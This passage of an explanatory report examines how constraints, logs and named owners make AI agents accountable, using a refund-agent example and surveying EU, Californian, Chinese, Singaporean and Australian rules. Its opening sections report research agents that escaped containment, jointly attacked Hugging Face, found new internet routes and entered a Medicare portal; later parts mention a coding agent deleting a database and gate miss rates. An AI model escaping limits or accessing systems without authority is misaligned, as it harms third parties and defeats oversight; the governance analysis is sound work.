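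The second delay, between OpenAI's discovery of the entry and its notice to the government, had nothing to do with missing records. OpenAI told the government on September 10, about four weeks after the discovery and 84 days after the entry. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on Guardian reporting, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had contacted Hugging Face on the day it found that company's credentials among its agents' files. A named person with a duty to warn victims by a set deadline could have prevented much of the delay in telling the government.

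The government was slow too. Staff read the email on September 11, but Services Australia did not notify the national signals intelligence agency until September 15 or ask OpenAI for details until September 22. An injured party also needs someone responsible for receiving warnings and acting on them.

### Rogue agents or management failure?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about agents that take dangerous actions nobody directed. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the independent investigators, also calls it a major warning shot. There is good reason for concern about the agents themselves. More than 90% of the agents active on the board before the attack joined the attack, and doubts about whether it was right rarely stopped them. They also found a new route to the internet within about a day of the restart. Axios' *AI's agent containment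 problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to this way of describing the case. They argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, and that investigators who start with the model's behaviour may help the company defend itself. They describe a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from the first observation on May 26 to the shutdown of the last version on July 29. They point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If employees think they could be fired for raising a concern, warnings are even less likely to reach the people who can act.

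Nguyen and colleagues overstate parts of their case. They mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their account of the June 27 alert, but METR and Redwood counted those on the new board in July, so the on-call staff did not ignore activity on that scale. They also write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled, but OpenAI's first attempt at a fix failed almost immediately, partly because the agents found software flaws that nobody had known about. A well-run company might have missed those flaws the first time.

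However, the word "rogue" understates OpenAI's part in the escapes. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, sometimes rewarded it for exploiting its surroundings, and given it tasks that may have had no solution. It then ran the tests without its usual monitors and restarted them after an incomplete fix. In Bouke's model, an agent escapes only if it attempts something out of scope and a barrier fails, and OpenAI's decisions affected both conditions.

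The agents' behaviour helps decide which barriers to build, and it shows that closing one known route is not enough. When deciding who should answer for the incidents, though, they are better described as a management failure. Even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could see on June 27 that agents were using a shared service in ways it had not intended.

A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating. They can ask questions the independent researchers' agreement left out, including who received the advice on June 27 and what the person who approved the restart on July 7 knew about the message board.

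## How do the three mechanisms support or weaken one another?

OpenAI's records were good enough to trace the June 27 alert to the right test, but nobody clearly had the job of deciding what it meant. Mechanisms can also weaken one another, since people who trust one may neglect another.

### Constraints and records

An organisation can use a log of blocked calls to find out which of its rules are wrong. Suppose the refund agent's log contains 40 calls that the 30-day rule blocked in one month, and 12 of them were for customers who had complained in time. The shop then knows that the rule is blocking refunds the shop owes, and roughly how often.

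Adding a rule after each failure works mainly against repeats of that failure. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 fixed rules for agents' actions. The rules' developers had written test cases and added a rule whenever a case exposed a gap. The rules missed 6.1% of the actions they should have blocked in those cases, but 52.9% in a separate set that covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials.

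A gate that works well may also lead people to stop reading the log. The closest evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The code had to pass automated checks before they could hand it in, and in two tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the checks did not detect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

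Every participant used the checks, so the study can't show how many defects people would have found without them. But the result fits research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which found that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

Participants seemed more alert straight after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defect was in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds more widely, reviewers will get few reminders to stay alert when a gate seldom blocks anything. The shop can guard against this by reviewing a fixed number of permitted refunds each week, however well the gate seems to work.

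### Records and ownership

A log lets an owner find failures that don't show in the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research organisation Data & Society, describes a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them. Its figures were close enough to the right answer to pass, but when the researchers reviewed the run, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. With different flies, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer.

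Records can also protect an owner who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) argues that OpenAI must record the evidence and reasons behind any decision to restart tests after an incident. A manager with such a record doesn't have to reconstruct her thinking after the result is known.

But a company can use the same log to blame someone who could not have acted on it. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the agent can do, seeing what it does, having control over it and having the chance to intervene in time. A log only shows what the agent did, and it may be too long to read. They cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. If a warning sign is buried in a log like that, a company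 can make the employee on duty a moral crumple zone by citing the log as evidence that she had been informed, even if she had no time to read it and no permission to stop the agent.

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in one lab and do not measure how often this happens. They want companies to give staff the time and authority that any owner needs, and to specify who can contest an agent's output before anyone relies on it.

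Staff may also avoid or falsify records that they expect managers to use against them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who worked with algorithmic systems, a category much broader than AI agents. Of these, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. But 23 reported that employees had pushed back against record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described people who changed data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. The survey doesn't show how much of the evasion came from fear of blame, and one respondent attributed it to poor technical skills. A tamper-evident log would make the bulk changes easier to detect, but people could still leave things out of it.

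An incomplete review can mislead an owner too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three security incidents after reviewing its test sessions, then found a fourth in sessions the review had omitted. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) concludes that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that the review was complete.

### Ownership and constraints

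A limit needs someone who can change it. Until the head of customer service corrects the 30-day rule, it will wrongly block some refunds, and staff may be tempted to issue them by hand, outside the harness, where the $100 cap does not apply.

She can also loosen limits for worse reasons, such as clearing a backlog. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports survey results from JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to IT systems and so benefits commercially from concern about weak oversight. In six months, the share of surveyed organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25%, while the share that let systems take such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. The figures don't show who relaxed the rules or why. Dropping review may be sensible where approvers were approving requests without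 checking them, provided that the organisation narrowed the agent's access at the same time.

An owner or approver may also accept whatever the gate allows. Hospitals have a similar problem when they require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, warns that responsibility may shift between the two nurses, and that a record of the second check does not show that it was independent. It also cites an earlier review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors. If the screen at the shop shows "all five rules passed", an employee's approval may also add little. She is more useful when she checks something the gate can't assess, such as the customer's photograph.

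### The audit of 63 public artifacts

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents to see how much they explain about these connections. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other items, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They favoured items with enough detail about how an agent runs, so the sample does not represent agents in general. One person did the main coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no independent check of it.

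| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (how the agent reaches outside systems) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Validation independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

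The rows for checkpoints, validation and recovery add up to 62 because each function did not apply to one artifact.

The contrast is smaller if partial descriptions also count. Tool mediation then appears in 55 artifacts and traces in 60. Checkpoints appear in 46, independent validation and recovery in 40 each, and contestation in 29. Many documents mention human review or rollback without explaining when the review happens or what the rollback can undo. The selection rule also favoured tools, because an artifact qualified only if it described at least one mechanism that mediates an agent's actions.

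Shi and DiFranzo stress that they measured whether controls are publicly visible, not whether they exist. A company may have a complaints desk and a tested rollback procedure that no paper mentions. Research papers also tend to describe new techniques, and complaints procedures are rarely new. None of the 46 papers clearly described a way to contest an action. The one artifact that did was a general work, not about agents, on designing AI systems that people can challenge.

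### Can observability replace accountability?

Shi and DiFranzo use this pattern to support their warning that observability, the ability to see what an agent did, can replace accountability. In their account, a company spares its users from watching each step, then offers them a trace when something goes wrong. The users have to find and prove the error after it is too late to prevent it.

The audit compares documents, so it can't establish that companies make this substitution. That would take evidence that organisations with better traces put less effort into stopping agents or compensating people. The OpenAI case fits part of the argument, but nothing public suggests that the company left decision rights unclear because it had monitoring.

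Records can also make accountability easier to obtain. A customer who can't find out what happened to her refund has little chance of getting it corrected. The claim is therefore more convincing as a warning about how companies might spend their money than as a description of what they do. Singh makes the related point that as the number of agents grows, monitoring produces more records without necessarily showing how the agents' actions are connected. Before paying for more detailed traces, a company should ask who will connect them and what that person can do about a problem.

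### One refund through seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo propose a test that follows a single action from when it is permitted to when someone contests it. Suppose a customer's $45 kettle arrives broken, and the agent refunds the card she paid with, as the shop's rules require. But she has since closed that card, so the bank returns the money to the shop.

| Stage | What the shop needs | What happens if it is missing |
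|---|---|---|
| Permission | A policy that allows this refund, and a customer entitled to request it | The agent pays because its credential works, whether or not anyone authorised the refund |
| Action | The exact change: $45 sent to a particular card | A summary such as "issue resolved" hides where the money went |
| Trace | A record linking her request, the policy, the payment and its return | The log ends at "accepted", so the shop believes she has the money |
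| Checkpoint | A pause before payment that shows her the amount and the card | She finds out which card the agent used when it is too late to object |
| Validation | A check against the payment service's own records | The agent vouches for its own refund |
| Recovery | Someone who can send the money another way | The rule about the original card blocks the repair |
| Contestation | A reference number and a person who reviews her complaint | She asks the agent again, and it repeats that the shop has paid |

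The agent followed every rule and the log was accurate when the harness wrote it, but the customer still hasn't received the refund. The rule that refunds must go to the original card is meant to stop thieves from redirecting them, but here it keeps the shop from paying someone it owes, so someone with the authority has to make an exception. That person needs a record from the payment service showing that the money came back, or customers could use the exception to get paid twice.

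Some gaps matter more than others, although Shi and DiFranzo write that the path "breaks at its weakest missing connection". The shop can do without a checkpoint on a $45 refund if it reliably repairs mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo themselves would require less checking for low-stakes actions and more for those that are hard to repair. Losing the complaints route is worse in this case, because the customer may be the only person who knows that anything went wrong. Comparing the log with the payment service's statement would partly fill that gap, because an employee could notice the returned $45 before she complains.

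### Redundant and independent protection

An extra mechanism reduces risk most when it fails for different reasons than those already in place. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad actions together miss 1% only if their failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this assumption explicit for layered safety measures. If both checks miss exactly the same actions, together they still miss 10%.

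Yang tested this on 560 actions that a gate should have blocked. The fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and one AI judge missed 10.5%. If those failures were independent, the rules and the judge would both have missed about eight actions, and they both missed seven. By the same calculation, two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed about six, but they both missed 29. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but caught none of the actions that the original rules and three AI judges had all missed.

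These results do not show that rules and AI judges fail independently in general, because no attacker was trying to get past both. On another collection, where every check missed most cases, the rules and judges failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Yang compared different kinds of constraint, but the same reasoning applies to logs and owners. Whether a mechanism is redundant depends on the failure. If the payment service repeats the harness's $100 cap, it protects the shop when the harness breaks or an agent finds a way round it. It doesn't stop a false $45 claim, which is under both caps. If the order record contains the wrong delivery date, the harness may approve a refund it should have rejected and log that the rule passed. An owner who reads only that log will agree with the decision. The courier's delivery record would be independent evidence,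 as long as the shop did not copy the wrong date from it.

Adding a mechanism can even make the others less effective. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* examines why adding guards at nuclear facilities may reduce security. Guards may fail from a common cause, leave the work to one another, or make people feel safe enough to take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Something similar could happen at the shop if an employee leaves the checking to the gate, or if a manager raises the refund cap because the log will show any mistakes.

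To measure whether an extra check is worth having, the shop could put past refunds with known outcomes through the gate and a human reviewer separately, then count the bad ones that both miss. Yang recommends testing the whole combination this way, because a check's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added.

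## Which mechanisms do laws and official guidance require?

The shop can test whether an extra check is worth having, but sometimes a law already requires one. Few laws yet do this for a refund agent. Some binding rules require logs and human supervision for a list of sensitive uses, and others make it harder for a company to escape liability after an agent causes harm. Detailed limits on what an agent can access appear mostly in voluntary guidance.

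| Instrument | What it requires or recommends | Whom it addresses | Force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Automatic logs kept for at least six months; oversight by people who can stop the system | Companies that supply or use AI for listed purposes | Binding, but most duties start on 2 December 2027 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's AB 316 | No particular safeguard; bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI | Binding since January 2026 | Compensation, if the claim succeeds |
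| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs kept for at least six months; a person responsible for cybersecurity | Operators of computer networks | Binding, but not written for agents | Fines on companies and on the managers directly responsible |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Limits, approval points, monitoring and allocated responsibilities | Organisations that use agents | Voluntary | None of its own |
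| Singapore Consensus | Ten principles, including least privilege and auditability | Developers, users of agents and cloud providers | Agreement among experts | None |
| US cybersecurity guidance | Least privilege, logging, human oversight and clear accountability | Organisations that adopt agents | Voluntary | None of its own |
| Australian reviews | Incident reporting; independent experts inside AI companies | AI companies | Proposals | Possible changes to criminal law |

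### The EU AI Act's duties

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for particular uses of AI, whether or not the system acts on its own. One group of these "high-risk" uses includes recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Another covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. An agent that rejects job applicants would normally fall in the first group. The refund agent is in neither group, although its supplier must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would usually be in neither group as well.

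Suppose an employer buys an agent that reads job applications, rejects some and invites other candidates to interview. The Act calls the agent's supplier the provider and the employer the deployer. Four articles divide the main work between them:

- Article 12 requires the provider to build the agent so that it records events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the agent in use.
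- Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. The employer must also keep the logs under its own control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

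Article 12 leaves most of the log's contents open. It lists minimum fields, such as the period of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. An employer could therefore keep its logs for the full six months and still lack a field its hiring policy depends on. The duty to keep logs also covers only those under one's own control, so the provider and the employer may each hold part of the record. None of these four articles requires anyone to combine the parts into a single trace.

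Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. If a job candidate learns after eight months that the agent misread her qualifications, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

Article 9 of the Act requires a form of constraint, since providers must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible before they rely on warnings or training. A narrow credential could help meet that duty, but the article doesn't prescribe one. Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the risk and the system's autonomy. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, so a provider could combine built-in limits with occasional human review.

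Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks from those models and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties are more relevant to the OpenAI incidents than the high-risk rules are, but they apply to the maker of a model, not to every company that builds an agent with it.

### Why most of the EU duties have not started

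The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and delayed them. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four articles. Older guides may still give the original date, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (April 2026) does.

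Loyens & Loeff report that lawmakers delayed enforcement because they wanted technical standards and support in place first. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the European Commission's guidelines and the systems for assessing compliance were also unfinished. That is a fair reason to wait, especially since Article 12 leaves so much to the standards. But the duties won't yet apply if an agent wrongly rejects a candidate in early 2027.

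The change postpones only certain duties, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. An employer that buys a recruitment agent now will probably still be using it in December 2027.

### California and the "AI did it" defence

California's AB 316 deals with liability after harm occurs. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a defendant can still dispute whether its conduct caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

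If the refund agent sends a customer's money to a stranger, the shop can't defend itself by saying that no employee chose the account. It can still argue that the customer typed the wrong account number or that the harness supplier introduced the error. The shop isn't automatically liable, and the customer must still prove the rest of her claim. The law also helps only people who know whom to sue, which would have been a problem for Scott Shambaugh.

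AB 316 doesn't require a cap, a log or an owner, but it gives companies a reason to adopt all three. A shop that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to limit them, and a log can help it prove that a supplier or customer was at fault. But the same log can help a customer prove that the shop ignored earlier warnings, so a shop worried about lawsuits might prefer to record less. This makes liability alone an unreliable way to get good records.

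Older US law can also bind a company to what its agent does. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, a contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because one helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If the refund agent agrees to replace a kettle, the shop can't reject the agreement merely because software made it. A court would still have to decide whether the agent had authority to make the promise. Baker McKenzie suggests that this may depend on the agent's permissions and on how the company presented it to customers.

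A user's permission may not be enough when an agent enters someone else's system. Baker McKenzie describe a lawsuit in which an online marketplace accused the developer of a browser agent of using customers' accounts and disguising the agent's activity as human browsing. A district court found that the marketplace was likely to succeed and temporarily barred the agent. It rejected, at that stage, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter the site. The order is on hold during an appeal. If the marketplace wins, a company that offers an agent will have to check the other site's rules as well as its user's instructions.

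### What the voluntary guidance adds

Singapore's framework is more specific about agents than the EU Act. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, then test and monitor it. It also recommends dividing responsibilities among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion. This comes close to combining all three mechanisms. However, the framework is voluntary, and dividing responsibilities among teams doesn't necessarily make one person answerable for the agent.

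The 2026 Singapore Consensus is further from law. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from AI companies and government institutes, worked on a report about research priorities and a companion report on managing agents. The companion report's third principle is auditability, which it lists under design and development, along with least privilege and traceable identity. It lists human oversight under operation and monitoring. Treating auditability as a design question makes sense because an auditor can't check a field that the harness never stored.

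None of the ten principles covers named owners or legal liability. The companion report spreads responsibility across developers, companies that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, because none of them can make an agent safe alone. That is realistic, but it leaves an injured person with several organisations to approach. The contributors acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives and accountability to use them.

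In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommend least privilege, logging, human oversight and clear accountability for agents, according to Baker McKenzie. The standards agency NIST is working on the narrower problem of agents' identity and authorisation. *Who Governs the Machine?* treats this project as a sign that authoritative US standards are coming. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, but they can become binding if a customer writes them into a contract or a law adopts them.

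A June 2026 presidential executive order has legal force within the government but doesn't set safety duties for companies. It directs the Department of Justice to prioritise crimes involving AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully. The order targets people who use agents for a criminal or unlawful purpose, so it less obviously applies to a company whose badly contained agent breaks into a system without anyone intending it.

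### China's general duties

According to *Who Governs the Machine?*, amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, adding provisions on AI and extending the law's reach abroad. The main AI provision concerns state support for research, ethics rules and risk monitoring, and doesn't specify how companies should control an agent.

The law's older duties are more concrete. Network operators must appoint someone responsible for cybersecurity and keep network logs for at least six months. For some violations, officials can fine the managers directly responsible as well as the company. The law combines records with named responsibility, which the EU Act does only in part.

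But a network log may lack information that an agent's trace would contain. It might show that the refund agent connected to the payment service at 10:32 without showing the customer's request or the policy that allowed the refund. The person responsible for cybersecurity may also have no authority over refund policy. The identity system in He and colleagues' paper could help link an agent to a legal person, but the paper describes a technical system, not a legal duty to use it.

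### Australia's proposals after the Medicare breach

Australian politicians have concentrated on what AI companies must disclose. In October 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee cited OpenAI's Medicare breach, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

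The government then accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI-related cyber risks. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommended that officials consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but it created no duty and set no start date. The review also raised possible criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

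The committee's final report followed in November and made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee supports a new AI safety regulator, which could receive incident reports and question companies about them.

A reporting deadline could have led OpenAI to notify the government sooner after it discovered the Medicare breach, but a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look for breaches earlier. Experts inside the company might help it find breaches earlier if they had access to the logs and time to examine them.

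### Why binding law favours records and company liability

Record-keeping appears in nearly all of these instruments, and two of the three binding laws in the table require it. Lawmakers can require a log without knowing which actions an agent will take, and an official can later check whether the log exists. Useful constraints depend much more on the task. A parliament could not sensibly set the refund cap for every shop, for example, so lawmakers tend to require companies to reduce risk and let them set the specific limits.

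Liability usually falls on the company because it can afford to pay. A manager who made the wrong decision may be unable to compensate thousands of customers. Lawmakers can impose duties on both. In finance, the UK regime for senior managers holds individuals to account without freeing their firms from responsibility.

These instruments are too few to establish a worldwide pattern, and the number of requirements is weak evidence of how well any of them works. Still, companies that follow only the binding rules could easily end up with plenty of records but no clear owner for their AI agents, particularly outside finance.

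### Does "human oversight" name anyone?

Under Article 26, the employer with the recruitment agent must assign people to oversee it. Just writing "human in the loop" in a policy would not be enough. But the employer doesn't have to publish their names or make one person responsible for the whole agent. A rota of trained recruiters could meet the requirement, even if none of them could change the hiring criteria.

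The rules for remote biometric identification come closer to requiring a named person. In most cases, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. But the people who verified a match may not be the ones who decided to use the system.

Article 17 also requires a provider to set out the responsibilities of its managers and other staff. This could produce a named owner at the provider, but the article concerns internal organisation and doesn't create a register of individuals whom regulators can fine. The Act's penalties for breaching these requirements generally fall on the company.

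This arrangement has some merit because it gives the overseer authority and support while the company pays any fine. That makes it harder to blame a junior recruiter for failures they had little control over, although the company could still do so internally. An employer that wants the benefits of ownership should also name a manager who can change the hiring policy, and give that manager the overseer's findings.

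Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. The trial with AI-trained doctors showed that awareness is a weak safeguard. The provider and employer would do better to test whether reviewers reject bad decisions.

### Who may see the logs?

Under the EU Act, the provider and deployer hold the logs, and Article 21 lets the authorities obtain the provider's logs on a reasoned request. A rejected candidate doesn't get the same access, but she can complain to the authorities and, in many cases, ask the employer to explain the AI's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. EU data-protection law also gives her a right to a copy of her personal data, which may include parts of the log but not necessarily the agent's permissions or internal rules.

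A lawsuit can produce more evidence. In California, a claimant can usually demand relevant documents from the defendant. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible. If a manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. The directive covers software and the loss of private data, so it could help someone whose agent deletes the family photographs, provided the product is newly sold. It doesn't cover the loss of business data, so it would not help a company in PocketOS's position.

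These routes favour people who already suspect that something went wrong and can afford to pursue it. A better rule for everyday decisions would let people see the record of the specific action that affected them, and challenge it, without a court order.

### Paperwork and small firms

One objection is that these duties will produce documents that nobody uses. Cobalt points out that documentation across providers and deployers takes continuing resources. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists reducing the regulatory burden among the amendment's aims. The UK's annual certification of bank staff shows that such checks can become a formality.

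The objection is stronger against written declarations than against automatic logs, which take little work to produce once the harness supports them. Officials could also check how records are used instead of counting documents. They might choose one rejected candidate and ask the employer to show what the agent read, which rule it applied and who could have changed the result, which an employer without a usable log could not do, even with a detailed policy manual.

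Small firms have a better case, because a shop with ten employees can't investigate a model supplier the way a bank can, yet the supplier's terms may make the shop responsible for checking everything. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers with fewer resources. It argues that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it.

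This is more a reason to move duties between companies than to abolish them. A harness supplier can build logging and a stop control once for thousands of customers, while each shop remains responsible for its own refund policy and for reading complaints. The EU Act already caps fines for smaller companies at the lower of its two limits instead of the higher. A company with €2 million in annual turnover would face a maximum fine of €60,000, not €15 million, for breaching the logging or oversight duties.

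A lower fine doesn't reduce the work of complying, and a small recruitment agency may still need outside help. But losing a job harms a candidate just as much whether the employer is small or large. Simpler forms and ready-made logging tools would help small employers without reducing protection for candidates.

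## How should the choice depend on the kind of harm?

Lawmakers can set safety rules for AI agents in advance, or make companies pay for the harm afterwards. Economists have compared the two approaches since the 1980s, mostly for accidents, drugs and pollution. Their reasoning applies fairly well to agents. It also applies inside a company, where an executive can set an agent's limits centrally or leave them to an owner who must answer for the results.

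### Shavell's comparison of rules and liability

The economist Steven Shavell identified four factors in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which appeared in a law journal in 1984:

- Knowledge of the risk. If companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, that favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- Ability to pay. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which favours rules.
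- The chance of escaping a lawsuit. A company that victims are unlikely to sue also has too little reason to take care.
- Administrative cost. Courts get involved only after harm, while a regulator also has to check companies that have harmed nobody. This often favours liability.

Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

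He worked out the effect of money and lawsuits in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident would cause. The best level of spending for society minimises

x + p(x) × h

A company that worries only about lawsuits instead minimises

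x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the victim sues, h is the harm, y is the company's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. Suppose an agent could do $1 million of damage, the company running it has $200,000, and victims would sue half the time. The company will choose its precautions as if the damage were only $100,000. Better records can raise q by showing victims whom to sue, but they don't increase the company's assets.

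Rules avoid this problem but have another. Because the regulator in the model doesn't know how much harm each company could do, it sets one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a company with average risk, so safer companies spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

### The four factors applied to agents

The shop knows its refunds better than any regulator does, but it may know little about how the AI model behaves when a task is impossible. The supplier may know more, and so may a regulator that receives incident reports from many companies. Shavell extends his model to cover a risk that only the regulator understands. If companies underestimate the risk, they take too little care, and a rule can correct this. For agents, this favours setting rules about common hazards, such as credentials that can delete a whole database, and leaving refund policy to the shop.

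Legal scholars disagree about how well anyone can judge these risks beforehand. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that advance rules can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in use, so remedies after harm deserve more attention. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes the opposing view, that advance regulation can prevent harms that lawsuits would only compensate. The unpredictability of agents also weakens liability, so *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether a company should be liable only for harm it could foresee.

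Whether an owner can pay for a harm depends on its size. The shop can easily cover a $45 refund, but a small software company may not be able to pay for a customer's lost database. An individual owner can usually pay even less. Once the possible harm exceeds everything an owner could lose, a larger harm gives her no further personal reason to prevent it. Naming an owner therefore can't replace limits on an agent that could do catastrophic damage.

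Insurance can help pay for harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurers already sell cover for AI liability, but that this settles who pays, not who is responsible. An insured company may also take less care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can still reduce harm overall if they monitor their customers, price each one's risk and refuse cover to those who ignore safety standards. He thinks insurers could help most with catastrophic accidents, but that a carefully designed law would need to require the makers of the most advanced AI to buy insurance. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

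An agent's operator can easily escape a lawsuit when nobody knows who they are, as in the matplotlib case. The same is true when the agent costs thousands of people $45 each, because few of them would sue over that amount. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that higher damages can make up for the lawsuits nobody brings. If a company pays in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm restore its reason to take care, provided it can afford them.

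Liability may also fall on the wrong party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the person who approves an agent's last step may face liability while the designer of the faulty memory system does not, which leaves the designer with less reason to fix it. Making the AI model's supplier liable might help, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows that this could either raise or lower safety spending, because liability gives companies more reason to invest in safety but reduces the profits that fund it. In one version of the paper's model, the supplier charges higher fees and safety spending doesn't change.

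Checking an agent's actions can cost much less than inspecting a factory, because a harness can check every refund in milliseconds. The main drawbacks of a gate are the legitimate work it blocks and the staff time needed to keep its rules up to date. Reviewing a random sample of logs costs the same whether or not anything went wrong, so in this respect it resembles regulation. Reviewing only the runs that customers complain about is closer to liability. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that checks triggered by harm cost less and should therefore be more detailed. For example, the shop could spend an hour reviewing each complaint but not each refund.

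### Can the harm be undone, how fast is it, and who notices?

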